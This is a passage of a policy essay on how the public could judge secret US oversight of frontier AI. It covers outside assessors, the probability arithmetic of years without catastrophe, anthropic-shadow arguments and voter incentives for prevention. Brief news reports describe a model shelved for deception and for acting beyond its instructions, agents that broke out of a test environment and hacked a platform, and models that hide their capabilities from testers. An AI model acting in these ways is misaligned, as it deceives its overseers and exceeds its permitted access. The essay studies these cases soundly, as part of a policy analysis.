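This is the most serious of the practical limits, because it affects a checker's future verdicts. A member who knows that the president can dismiss her may soften a report without being asked. People can at least see a dismissal, even though they can't see whether the reviewers of AI models missed something last month. When the board lost most of its members, the public could see that and judge how much the administration wanted independent review.

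### Outside assessors for the NSA's AI standards

The most concrete current proposal for checking the US review of frontier AI comes from the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington research group. Its *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) argues that no outside expert is in a position to catch errors, because the NSA director both helps to set the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. It recommends that the Department of Defense appoint outside assessors and that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners based on the functions they perform.

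The assessors would come from federally funded research and development centres, which are private or university-run organisations that work mainly for the government under long contracts. The federation names four candidates: a national-security centre at the non-profit company MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. These centres have secure buildings, technical staff and experience in AI and cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the federal scheme in which outside assessors test cloud services before agencies authorise them. The federation admits that the extra step would take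 time and money but thinks this is manageable because the centres already work for the department.

A second group of specialists would probably improve the tests. They might notice that a benchmark misses a whole class of attack, or that the threshold makes no sense. Using them would also avoid the delay that Liberty complained of, since the centres already employ cleared people.

The federation shows that the centres have no stake in the AI companies' success, but they would be checking the NSA, and they are not independent of it. The NSA belongs to the department that would appoint them, and the federation counts their existing relationships with the agencies as a qualification. The NSA also sponsors the centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses. An engineer there might be honest and still hesitate to tell the agency that pays for her laboratory that its flagship test is poor.

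A related proposal might reduce this problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a new centre of the same kind that would sit under the Commerce Department and could compete with industry for staff. Its funding would at least come from a different department than the NSA's, although both would still belong to the same administration.

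The assessors would also have to tell the public what they concluded. If they reported only to the agencies, they would be more like consultants than like the board, and people outside would have no more reason to trust the review than they do now. Even a sound standard would not show that the review had achieved anything. To find out whether it had, somebody would have to examine the cases in which officials asked a company to change or delay a model, as the board examined the 12 phone-record cases.

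Congress could do this itself or create a body to do it. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Patrick Tucker, 2026) reported in August that lawmakers were attacking the administration's "ad-hoc" approach, but the public does not know whether any committee has read the framework. The intelligence committees have a general legal right to information about intelligence activities. It is debatable whether testing an American company's product counts as an intelligence activity, and the administration may prefer to leave that unsettled.

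Two bills would give Congress more information. According to Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 provides for independent audits and security testing of frontier systems, and the AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees when it receives a report of a serious incident. Members would learn about the models from the audits, but not necessarily about the officials who review those models. Incident reports would reach Congress only after something had gone wrong. Members could ask the reviewers for a classified briefing in the meantime, but unless their own staff could open the test files, they would depend on the reviewers' account, much as the Justice Department's lawyers depended on the CIA's.

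## What years without a catastrophe prove about an overseer

Arithmetic shows that a year without an AI catastrophe is only slight evidence that a secret overseer works. People who would justify the overseer by its results tend to count each such year in its favour, while others reply, mostly correctly, that such a year could mean anything. Members of Congress who cannot open the test files have little more evidence than the public, which mostly sees that no catastrophe has happened.

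### Ten quiet years in numbers

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a year without a catastrophe suggests that an overseer is effective, just as it does for a checker's approval. Suppose an effective overseer leaves a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe each year and a useless one leaves 5 per cent (these figures are invented, since nobody knows the real ones). The probability of a year without a catastrophe is then 99 per cent under the effective overseer and 95 per cent under the useless one, so the ratio is 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. On these figures, such a year is only weak evidence that the overseer is effective, because it is almost as likely under a useless one.

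If each year's risk is independent of the others, the yearly ratios multiply. Ten years without a catastrophe therefore favour "effective" by (0.99/0.95)^10, or about 1.5 to 1. Someone who initially gave the overseer an even chance of being effective should now put that chance at about 60 per cent.

If a catastrophe happens in the eleventh year, confidence that the overseer is effective drops from 60 per cent to about 23. A catastrophe that year had a 1 per cent chance under the effective overseer and a 5 per cent chance under the useless one, so the evidence favours "useless" by five to one. It would take about 39 more quiet years to return to 60 per cent. This large drop follows from the same rule that made the quiet years count for so little. Confidence stays well above zero because even an effective overseer has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe in a decade.

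It takes about 72 years without a catastrophe to reach 95 per cent confidence on that evidence alone. An effective overseer has a slightly less than even chance of going that long without one.

Quiet years also do little to settle arguments. Over the quiet decade, a sceptic's confidence in the overseer rises from 20 to 27 per cent and an admirer's from 80 to 86, so the gap between them narrows by only one point.

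The result depends heavily on how dangerous the world would be without effective oversight. In each row below, the effective overseer cuts the risk to a fifth, and the observer starts at 50 per cent:

| Yearly risk under a useless and an effective overseer | Confidence after ten quiet years | Confidence if a catastrophe follows in year eleven | Quiet years needed to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 4% | 86% | 55% | 17 |
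| 5% and 1% | 60% | 23% | 72 |
| 1% and 0.2% | 52% | 18% | 366 |

Years without a catastrophe are stronger evidence that an overseer works if catastrophes would have been likely without it. A lifeguard can build a convincing record in one summer on a beach where swimmers get into trouble every week, but might need a lifetime to do so on a calm lake. A decade without a catastrophe therefore gives people who think AI is extremely dangerous the most reason to credit the overseer, and gives almost none to people who think the danger is exaggerated.

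### What zero events can rule out

That comparison needs an invented risk for each kind of overseer. When an operation has gone well for every patient so far, surgeons don't need to invent a risk to work out how dangerous it could still be. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a rule that the statistician Hanley published in 1983. If none of n patients has had a complication, a surgeon can be 95 per cent confident that the probability of one is at most 3/n.

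The rule is an approximation for more than 30 patients. For a short record, the exact method is to solve (1 − p)^n = 0.05, where p is the yearly risk at which n quiet years would happen only 5 per cent of the time. Five quiet years are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a yearly risk of up to about 45 per cent. Showing that the risk is below 1 per cent, at the same confidence level, takes about 299 quiet years.

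The encyclopedia article *Rule of three (statistics)* gives the example of a test in which 300 randomly chosen parachutes all open. That result supports the claim that fewer than 1 in 100 parachutes of that kind will fail. A factory could run that test in a week, but an overseer judged by years without a catastrophe gets only one trial a year.

The 45 per cent figure is an upper limit on the risk given a five-year record, not an estimate of the risk itself. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* calls the rule of three pessimistic and warns that the pessimism compounds when people combine several probabilities. A planner who used the upper limit for both the chance of an attack and the chance that it succeeds would get a far more pessimistic result than either record justifies.

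*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends estimating a risk from all the available information, not just the fact that it hasn't happened yet, because it is "better to be candid than conservative". This is sensible advice, but the public would find it hard to follow because the overseer keeps secret most of the information that would narrow the range of plausible risk, such as how models behave in its tests.

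### Why old years count for less

O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, an extract from a business-statistics textbook, notes that the rule of three applies only to independent events with a constant probability. The probability of a catastrophe from frontier AI changes as models become more capable. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company released the first model that it treated as having "High" cyber capability in February 2026, and on 1 September it rated a new model, Astra, "Critical". That rating means Astra can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The absence of a catastrophe in 2024 is therefore very little evidence about whether an overseer can cope with such a model.

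Suppose, in the worked example, that models were weak in eight of the ten quiet years, so that the yearly risk was only 0.5 per cent with a useless overseer and 0.1 per cent with an effective one. The last two years had the original risks of 5 and 1 per cent. Ten quiet years are then only about 1.12 times as likely with an effective overseer as with a useless one, and confidence that the overseer is effective rises from 50 per cent to 53 instead of 60. The eight early years together provide less evidence than one of the later years.

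President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 six months ago. At the example's original rates, six months without a catastrophe would raise an observer's confidence in the US review from 50 per cent to about 50.5 per cent. Even that overstates the increase, because the framework was not finished until August.

The overseer's ability can also lapse while its record stays clean. Testers who are good at spotting attack code may not know how to examine a model that hides what it can do, so their earlier successes, though genuine, would be a poor guide to how well they will perform the next year.

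### Other explanations for the quiet

Developers also hold back dangerous models, sometimes for their own reasons. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company's head of safety systems said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that internal testing revealed the problems. If OpenAI's decision made the following months safer, the public has no reason to credit the government.

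OpenAI also showed restraint in other ways that summer and autumn. Its agents had broken out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The journalist Deepa Seetharaman reported that OpenAI then paused much of its model development for two weeks to improve its defences. It also delayed Astra's release while it strengthened the safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that OpenAI announced its pause days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down.

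Careful developers limit what a quiet record can ever show. Suppose an observer thinks three stories are equally likely:

- The overseer is effective and the developers are careless, which leaves a yearly risk of 1 per cent.
- The overseer is useless but the developers are careful, which also leaves 1 per cent.
- The overseer is useless and the developers are careless, which leaves 5 per cent.

Ten years without a catastrophe raise the probability that the overseer is effective from 33 per cent to about 38. They raise the probability that the overseer is useless but developers are careful by the same amount, because a record without catastrophes is equally likely in both cases. However many such years pass, the probability that the overseer is effective can never exceed 50 per cent. The figures are the same if the second case is instead that AI was never very dangerous.

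The overseer may also deserve part of the credit when a company acts alone. A company may shelve a model because it expects the government to object, and it would have little reason to say so. Outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra was among the unnamed models that, by VandeHei's account, the administration rejected or pulled back. Public reports suggest that OpenAI shelved it because of the company's own standards, and for now that is the better-supported explanation. A checker with security clearance could test it against the dates in the company's and the government's files.

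Vaccine researchers address problems like these by comparing places. If twenty countries had the same kind of AI overseer and disasters struck each country independently, together they could accumulate 72 disaster-free years in less than four. But many of the feared harms would cross borders. An attack on software used worldwide would hit countries with and without an overseer, so until it happened they would all have the same clean record. Blame would be equally hard to assign, because a disaster caused by a foreign open-weight model would count against the American overseer's record even though the voluntary framework reportedly excludes such models.

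For harms that would stay within one country, such as an attack on its power grid, comparing countries with and without overseers might eventually help show whether overseers work. But attackers choose their targets for political reasons, so a small neutral country with no overseer might suffer fewer attacks than the United States with an excellent one.

### Disasters that would leave no witnesses

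A catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that this makes the historical record misleading, because people can only find themselves in a world where no such disaster has happened. ("Anthropic" comes from the Greek word for human and has nothing to do with the AI company.) The paper lists AI among the threats to humanity's survival but mainly discusses natural ones, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes.

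In the simplest model used by Ćirković and his co-authors, a giant eruption has an even chance of happening in a given period, and humans have a one-in-ten chance of surviving it. Out of 100 such histories, 50 have no eruption, 45 have an eruption that kills everyone, and five have an eruption with survivors. People survive to look back in 55 histories, and only five of those, or one in 11, include an eruption. The true chance of one in two is 5.5 times higher. This gap grows as the eruption gets deadlier. For events that would certainly kill everyone, Ćirković and his co-authors say people should have "no confidence" in estimates based on history.

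In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) had already raised the problem for cosmic disasters that would destroy the Earth. They tried to avoid it by using the date the Earth formed, rather than human survival, as evidence. If such disasters were common, observers would probably live on a planet that had formed early, before one struck, but the Earth formed fairly late.

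If nobody would survive the catastrophe in the worked example, anyone who looks back on ten years will see no catastrophe, whichever kind of overseer was in charge. On the anthropic-shadow view, the likelihood ratio is then exactly one, and confidence stays at 50 per cent.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, not on whether they could have had different evidence. He imagines a Martian who watches the Earth from a planet with no risk of extinction. She could have seen humanity die out, so she can treat its long survival as a sign that deadly eruptions are rare. A human with the same facts should reach the same conclusion. Thomas accepts that survivors tend to find fewer eruptions in their past than the true rate suggests. But long survival is also evidence that eruptions are rare, and he shows that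 the two effects cancel out.

The same reasoning applies to overseers. If there were 1,000 worlds with an effective overseer and 1,000 with a useless one, and every catastrophe killed everyone, people would still be alive after ten years in about 904 of the first group and 599 of the second. Of the surviving worlds, 60 per cent would have an effective overseer, the same figure the ordinary calculation gave.

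*Against Anthropic Shadow*, a 2022 forum post, uses Russian roulette to argue that survival is evidence of safety. A player picks at random between a gun that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000, pulls the trigger and survives. Common sense suggests that she probably has the safer gun. One commenter, Jonas Moss, initially held that she had learned nothing. The post replies that she should then be willing to switch guns for a second round. But a player who switches has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving both rounds, while one who keeps the same gun has about an even chance.

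Another post, *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*, argues that anthropic shadow fails under both main theories of how to reason from one's own existence. But Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, still thinks survival bias may hide the true rate of natural catastrophes, and worries that one may be overdue and easy for humans to set off.

The replies seem right, but for an overseer the dispute is only about whether a quiet decade should leave an observer at 50 or 60 per cent, so survival is weak evidence either way. Most of the disasters that the US reviewers are known to worry about, such as cyberattacks and broken encryption, would also leave many witnesses.

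### What insiders see in a quiet year

The organisational theorist Karl Weick would probably say that this arithmetic measures the wrong thing. He studied organisations that run dangerous operations with few accidents, and his examples in the interview *Sense and Reliability* (2003) include nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and air-traffic control teams. Weick and his co-author Kathleen Sutcliffe call safety a "dynamic non-event", a stable outcome that people produce by constant adjustment. Planes don't collide over a city because controllers change their headings and heights all day. The controllers make hundreds of decisions that passengers never see, including some that the controllers would not want to repeat.

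On this view, a quiet year is a single observation only for outsiders. Staff see which flaws the testers found, how the companies responded and which small surprises might lead to something larger. Such evidence can be far stronger than a clean record. Suppose a company's engineers know of five serious flaws in a model and wait to see whether the government's testers find them. If effective testers find a flaw like that 80 per cent of the time and useless ones 40 per cent, each discovery doubles the odds that the testers are effective. Finding all five raises an even chance to 97 per cent, so a few weeks of testing can show more than 72 quiet years. (Trials with planted flaws work the same way.)

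Weick's point is the best reason to take an overseer's staff seriously when they say their work is why there has been no catastrophe. It also explains why they may be sincerely baffled by outsiders who think nothing is happening.

But insiders can misread what they see. The space shuttle flew 24 missions without losing a crew before *Challenger* broke up in January 1986. That record was compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a risk of up to about 12 per cent per flight. Engineers had seen hot gas damage the seals in the booster rockets on earlier missions, which is the kind of inside evidence Weick values, but managers had come to accept the damage, partly because every shuttle had returned safely. Weick and Sutcliffe recognise this danger.

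Air-traffic controllers also learn quickly from their mistakes, since a screen shows within seconds that two planes have passed too close. A tester who clears a dangerous AI model may not find out for years. Weick thought that organisations must increase their "human complexity" to match the complexity of their technology, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Organizational culture as a source of high reliability* (2019), a US health agency's summary of his 1987 paper. That standard is hard to meet for a testing centre that lost two directors in 2026.

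Even if the staff are right about their own work, the public can't use evidence it never sees. Weick gives outsiders a good reason to ask for that evidence, but not to assume it is favourable.

### Would a useless overseer have produced the same evidence?

Anything an overseer offers as proof, whether it comes from inside or outside, should be judged by whether we would be just as likely to see it if the overseer were ineffective. If we would, it should not change anybody's mind, however impressive it sounds.

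A quiet year and a count of finished work both do badly on this test. The US testing centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but an incompetent office could have done the same. Praise from the companies is no better, since a lenient overseer might well get more of it. The phone-records programme failed a similar test after the oversight board reviewed its cases.

The published assessment of Kimi K3 is better evidence about an overseer than years without a catastrophe. It measured how far each model got through a 32-step attack on a simulated network, which an incompetent office could hardly have done. This is reasonable evidence that the testers are technically competent. It does not show that anyone would act on a bad result for an American model, because a useless overseer with skilled testers could have published the same figures.

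The encryption episode is mixed evidence that the overseer was useful. A useless overseer would have received the same warnings from the companies, but it might not have turned them into practical advice like the guidance of 2 December.

The dated files that a cleared checker could compare would be better evidence. A useless overseer might get lucky and find one dangerous flaw that the developer had missed, but it would struggle to find several.

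A catastrophe raises the opposite question of whether an effective overseer could have suffered it too. In the worked example, an effective overseer would suffer one about once a century. Confidence should fall less than the arithmetic alone suggests if investigators find that the testers looked for the right danger with the best methods available, and much further than 23 per cent if they find that nobody opened the file.

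## Whether voters and governments reward prevention

Even if quiet years prove little, people may credit an overseer for them or decide that they never needed it. Its sociological legitimacy, and perhaps its budget, depends on which they do. Americans tell pollsters that they want governments to prevent disasters, but at elections they seem to reward mostly help that reaches them directly, which a secret overseer can't offer.

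### What voters rewarded between 1988 and 2004

The best-known evidence comes from natural disasters. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared US federal disaster spending with the vote in about 3,100 counties at the presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. It separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences and hurricane planning. It then tested whether the president's party did better than usual in a county after the government had spent more than usual there. This method controls for national swings and lasting differences between counties, but not for every local change that might affect both spending and votes.

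When the government raised relief spending in a county from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there. By the study's estimate, raising relief spending by 1 per cent nationwide, or about $122 million, won the party some 4,500 votes, or roughly $27,000 per vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote.

Healy and Malhotra also estimated that an extra 1 per cent of preparedness spending, about $6.7 million, cut damage over the next election cycle by about $49 million. That is a little over $7 saved for each dollar, or about $15 once they added later savings and allowed for interest and wear. Other writers often quote the $15, but it is a rough figure that could be anywhere from about $3 to $27, given the margin of error in the underlying estimate. The next project on the government's list would also probably save less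 than the average one. Even $3 would be a good return, yet the government spent about $195 million a year on preparedness and $3 billion on relief.

Voters may ignore preparedness spending, despite its value, because nobody can observe what a storm would have done without the levee, but the county data could not test this explanation. The data did show that voters rewarded only relief paid directly to individuals. Collective relief, such as clearing debris, won no more votes than preparedness did. An AI overseer does not make payments to individuals, so even a competent and visible response to an AI disaster might earn it little gratitude.

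One hopeful exception was Project Impact, a programme in the late 1990s through which the Federal Emergency Management Agency gave 57 communities grants of up to $1 million each and brought local businesses and leaders into disaster preparations. Between 1996 and 2000 the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 points better in those counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, since the chosen communities may have differed in other ways.

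Researchers disagree about how long voters remember a disaster. *The Electoral Consequences of Natural Disasters* (2025), a study of local elections, found that incumbents benefited only when a disaster struck shortly before the vote, not when it struck six or nine months earlier. Healy and Malhotra found that relief in the final year had much the same effect as relief over three years. Bechtel and Hainmueller found in 2011 that gratitude for relief could last several years.

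Voters who react to disasters may be acting rationally. *Learning about Voter Rationality* (2023) uses a formal model to show that a disaster can change votes even if nobody blames the government for causing it, because voters get a chance to learn how good their officials are. They learn much less about this in a year without a disaster.

### What people say they want

*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short 2024) argues that political scientists have drawn the wrong lesson from the county results. Healy and Malhotra measured votes, not preferences, so their data cannot show whether people dislike prevention or never hear about it.

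The three researchers surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021, and 2,104 more in 2023 to check whether the pandemic alone explained the answers. When asked whether the government should put prevention or relief first, 69 per cent chose prevention and 20 per cent chose relief. Most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government also chose prevention. Before the survey mentioned either idea, 30 per cent of respondents brought up prevention in their own words and 33 per cent brought up relief, so the questions do not seem to have created the preference.

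Each respondent also rated four imaginary governors running for re-election. One had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention, and another had done the same for relief. The third had declined to spend more on prevention, and the fourth had declined to spend more on relief. Spending on prevention raised a governor's support 3.3 times as much as spending on relief. The share of respondents who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and 1.5 for relief.

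Imaginary governors are a weak test of real elections, so Gilens and colleagues also looked for statewide votes on disaster prevention between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved 82 per cent of the 11 measures that legislatures had put on the ballot, compared with 75 per cent of such measures on all subjects. That difference amounts to less than one measure out of 11. The results do show that people will vote to pay for prevention when asked directly. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) goes further and says that Americans vote for candidates who put prevention first, but the study tested this only with imaginary candidates.

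These findings are compatible with the county results if voters like prevention but rarely learn who provided it. Survey respondents, by contrast, were told exactly what each governor had done. Gilens and colleagues say that voters favour prevention at least when prevention and relief are "equally observable and salient", a condition that a secret overseer fails almost by definition because the public cannot see what it prevents.

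Other experiments suggest that people also need to hear that prevention works. Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, asked Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparation and disaster relief. The typical respondent gave 48 per cent to preparation. People who first read that preparation reduces damage gave it about 13 per cent more than those who did not.

Hartmann (2023), in *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*, ran a similar test in southern Malawi, where floods come almost every year. Villagers chose between two imaginary candidates for parliament after a flood. What each candidate had tried to do, and whether it had worked, varied at random. Villagers gave more credit for efforts at relief than for efforts at preparedness, but they valued preparedness that had worked about as much as relief that had worked. They also seemed to give more credit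 for preparedness after seeing it succeed in earlier rounds. On this evidence, voters doubt that prevention will work until they see results, and the public never sees a confidential AI overseer's successes.

Some real voters outside the United States have rewarded prevention. Hartmann cites a study of Brazilian droughts in which the president's party gained from spending on both prevention and relief, though more reliably from relief. In *Voters Can Reward Climate Adaptation Policy*, Calacino and Martinez-Alvarez studied a programme that helped Mexico City households cope with water shortages. Families know when such a programme helps them, so the study is a poor guide to how voters respond to prevention that nobody sees.

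Experiments during the pandemic were less encouraging. In April 2020, Acharya, Gerring and Reeves (2020), in *Is health politically irrelevant?*, surveyed 3,648 people in India, Britain and the United States and showed some of them key facts about Covid-19. Reading the facts made little difference to support for the governing party. *Being close to an election does not make health more politically relevant* (2021) reported similar results from a second American survey, three weeks before the 2020 presidential election. But people in lockdown had probably heard most of the facts already, so the experiments may be better evidence of the limits of providing information than of whether voters care how governments handle a catastrophe.

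Politicians may also misjudge what voters want. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises research from 2022 in which state legislators overestimated how much the public cared about relief. A legislator who believes that prevention wins no votes has little reason to publicise it, and voters can't reward prevention they never hear about.

### The Year 2000 computer problem

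People can think prevention was unnecessary even when it was expensive, public and apparently successful. Many twentieth-century computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would read 2000 as 1900. A bank's computer might miscalculate a century of interest, and engineers worried about power stations and air-traffic control. Governments and companies spent several years finding and repairing the faulty code, at a worldwide cost commonly estimated at $300 billion or more.

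Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Many people concluded that the Y2K bug had been a hoax, or at least a profitable exaggeration by computer consultants, which understandably annoyed the programmers who had fixed it.

Sceptics of the Y2K repairs had a better argument than the lack of disruption. Italy, Russia and South Korea had reportedly done far less to prepare than the United States or Britain, and they also got through the new year without serious trouble, as did many small businesses that had done almost nothing. The Australian economist John Quiggin argued that much of the work was wasted, and that in many cases it would have been cheaper to wait and repair whatever broke.

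Defenders reply that the less prepared countries depended less on computers and used a lot of software that its American makers had already fixed. They also point to faults that programmers found by setting systems' clocks forward and watching them fail. A few faults got through. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong results from a screening test for Down's syndrome.

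Both sides are probably partly right. The tests show that some repairs were necessary, and the comparison between countries suggests that rich countries also paid for many unnecessary ones. Nobody has settled how much of the money went to each kind.

An AI overseer would have a harder time defending itself. The date problem had a known deadline, anyone with the code could look for it, and the campaign was public. If that did not convince people that the danger had been real, an overseer that works in secret against an attack with no date can hardly expect to do better. It does have one similar kind of evidence, since its testers can record a model carrying out an attack before the company repairs it, but somebody outside would have to see the recording.

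### When a visible measure beats a better one

If people can reward only what they see, officials have a reason to take visible actions. Bueno de Mesquita (2007), in *Politics and the Suboptimal Provision of Counterterror*, develops this argument in a formal model with voters, a government and a terrorist group.

The government can spend money on visible measures that stop one tactic, such as airport metal detectors that stop hijackers with guns, or on invisible measures that work against many tactics, such as placing an informant inside a terrorist group. The government either cares less about security than voters do or wants to keep some of the money for its own purposes. Voters cannot tell whether it has paid for informants or pocketed the money, so they can base re-election only on the visible measures. The government therefore buys more metal detectors than would be best for security,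 and terrorists switch to a tactic that the detectors don't stop.

The waste is greatest when the government is especially self-interested and when terrorists have many tactics to choose from. Voters can reduce it by making re-election more valuable to the government, for example by demanding less from the government in areas other than security. In the model, voters may know that informants work better and still insist on metal detectors, because they can at least check that the detectors exist.

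An example with invented numbers shows when an overseer would make the same choice. Suppose the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe is 5 per cent and the overseer can afford only one of two measures that cost the same. A visible measure, such as publicly banning a risky model, would cut the risk to 4 per cent. An invisible one, such as secretly helping power companies repair their software, would cut it to 2 per cent. The public gives the overseer one point of approval for the visible measure and none for the invisible one. If a catastrophe happens, the overseer loses a large amount of approval whichever measure it chose.

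| Approval lost in a catastrophe | Expected change with the visible measure | Expected change with the invisible measure | Choice of an overseer that wants approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 points | 1 − (0.04 × 40) = −0.6 | 0 − (0.02 × 40) = −0.8 | Visible |
| 60 points | 1 − (0.04 × 60) = −1.4 | 0 − (0.02 × 60) = −1.2 | Invisible |

The invisible measure lowers the yearly risk by two percentage points more than the visible one, so the overseer will choose it only if a catastrophe would lose it more than 50 times the approval that the visible measure brings. Otherwise it chooses the visible measure, which protects people less. If it does so every year for ten years, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 34 per cent instead of 18 per cent.

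An overseer is more likely to choose the visible measure, which is the worse choice, if it expects to share the blame for a catastrophe. If it would lose 60 points by taking all the blame but expected other agencies to take half, it would expect to lose only 30 and would choose the visible measure. The US review of frontier AI, which reportedly has no single responsible office, may have this problem.

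Giving the invisible measure some credit has the opposite effect. In the first row of the table, the overseer would switch to the secret repairs if a report from a security-cleared checker earned it more than a fifth of a point for them. The public would have to believe the checker, but wouldn't need to know which power stations the overseer had helped.

Officials also care about the people a catastrophe would hurt, and an official who gave those lives much weight would choose the invisible measure in both rows. The example is meant only to isolate how seeking approval affects the decision, and it doesn't describe how any real official thinks.

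### Why honest officials may forgo worthwhile prevention

In Bueno de Mesquita's model, the government spends too much on the protection that voters can see. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) explains how a government might spend too little on prevention even when voters can see all of it.

Their model depends on what voters know. As Hartmann sets it out, voters see how much an official spends on prevention, whether a disaster happens and how much relief follows, but they don't know how likely the disaster was to begin with or whether the official is corrupt. A corrupt official would spend on prevention even when it did voters no good, because she can take a share of the money.

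Suppose prevention is worthwhile in one case out of five, and one official in ten is corrupt. At first, honest officials spend on prevention only when it is worthwhile, while corrupt ones always spend. Out of 100 officials, all 10 corrupt ones and 18 of the 90 honest ones spend, so an official who spends has a 10 in 28 chance of being corrupt, or about 36 per cent. Her challenger, about whom voters know nothing, has a 10 per cent chance. Voters who want an honest official should therefore choose the challenger.

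An honest official who wants to keep her job anticipates this, so she stops spending on prevention even when it is worthwhile. Voters would then conclude that anyone who spends is corrupt, so corrupt officials who want to keep their jobs stop spending too. Voters know that in one case out of five they are missing worthwhile protection, but they re-elect the official because a challenger is just as likely to be corrupt and would behave the same way.

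Gailmard and Patty prove a similar result in general. Fully rational voters can be certain that officials spend less on prevention than is good for voters, re-elect those officials at very high rates, and still punish any official who spends more.

The surveys only weakly support the assumption about corruption. Hartmann found no evidence that it explained the Malawians' doubts about preparedness, and the Americans in Gilens and colleagues' survey did not consider the risk of misspent money an especially good reason to prefer relief. But the argument should apply to any private benefit from unnecessary prevention. If a spy agency asks for more money to test AI models, people might reasonably suspect that it wants a larger staff or an early look at useful code-breaking methods, and secrecy makes that suspicion harder to dispel.

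Officials can also suffer for having acted. In the model in *To Act or not to Act?* (2020), voters remove an official if disaster strikes, but they may also punish her for precautions that they later judge wasteful. Her choices serve voters fairly well when they judge her past actions, and better than when they consider only how competent she seems. In the second case, a competent official ignores what she privately knows about the danger, much as officials do in Prat's model of reputation. The public could not easily judge an AI overseer by its past actions, since it rarely learns what the overseer did.

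### What an AI overseer might be tempted to do

An overseer that can't show its results can still describe the threat. Intelligence officials exaggerated their successes in the case of the 54 plots, and an AI overseer could as easily exaggerate the dangers, perhaps gaining a larger budget. The public can't check either kind of claim. *Preferences for Prevention* (2023) describes an experiment, with real money at stake, in which people assumed that expensive problems have expensive solutions. Someone who thinks this way will accept spending a huge sum to prevent a huge disaster even if a cheap fix would work, and may doubt that an office with $10 million a year can do anything useful about superhuman hackers.

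The encryption episode doesn't fit this pattern well. The NSA played down the danger in its public statement in December. An agency that wanted to frighten people could easily have said something more alarming.

An overseer can also look useful by publicly blocking a model. The whole industry noticed when the Commerce Department's directive led Anthropic to take two models offline in June 2026, whereas hardly anyone would have noticed officials helping a water company repair its software. But there is no public evidence that officials issued the directive for show. If the administration later rejected several other models, as VandeHei reports, it did not announce the rejections, though a body mainly seeking public credit would have.

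Visibly tough measures can also reduce cooperation. *Terrorism Prevention and Electoral Accountability* models a government, a voter and a minority community that all want to prevent terrorism. When the voter cares more about prevention, the government steps up the measures it directly controls. The community then cooperates less, and everyone may end up less safe. AI companies are in a somewhat similar position, because the US review depends on them to volunteer their models and report what they find. If they expect a public ban in response, they may keep quiet. This doesn't seem to have happened so far. Anthropic and OpenAI told the government about their progress on encryption in the months after the June directive, though outsiders can't know whether they held anything back.

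The opposite danger is that people lose interest and the money runs out, and New Orleans is the standard example. After Hurricane Betsy flooded the city in 1965, the federal government began to improve its levees. The planned completion date slipped from 1978 to 1991 and then to 2008, so the work was unfinished when Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005. In late 2006, 30 per cent of residents named the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 per cent named hurricane protection as their top concern. The two questions differed, so the true fall was probably smaller, but it is still striking only three years after the flood.

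Governments do fund some kinds of prevention. Healy and Malhotra point out that the United States spent heavily, perhaps too heavily, on airline security after the attacks of September 2001. Passengers see that security every time they fly, and they remember why it is there. The public doesn't see AI testing and has no comparable event to remember. The NSA could probably survive a decade in which nothing happened, because it has many other jobs to justify its budget, but the testing centre at the Commerce Department has only one job and no longer publishes the reports that might remind Congress what the money is for.

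### Public trust in government oversight of AI

Surveys from 2025 suggest that Americans want AI regulation but doubt that their government will do it well. In a Gallup survey, 80 per cent wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if these slowed development. In a Pew Research Center report from April, 58 per cent of adults worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21 per cent that it would go too far. But 62 per cent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively.

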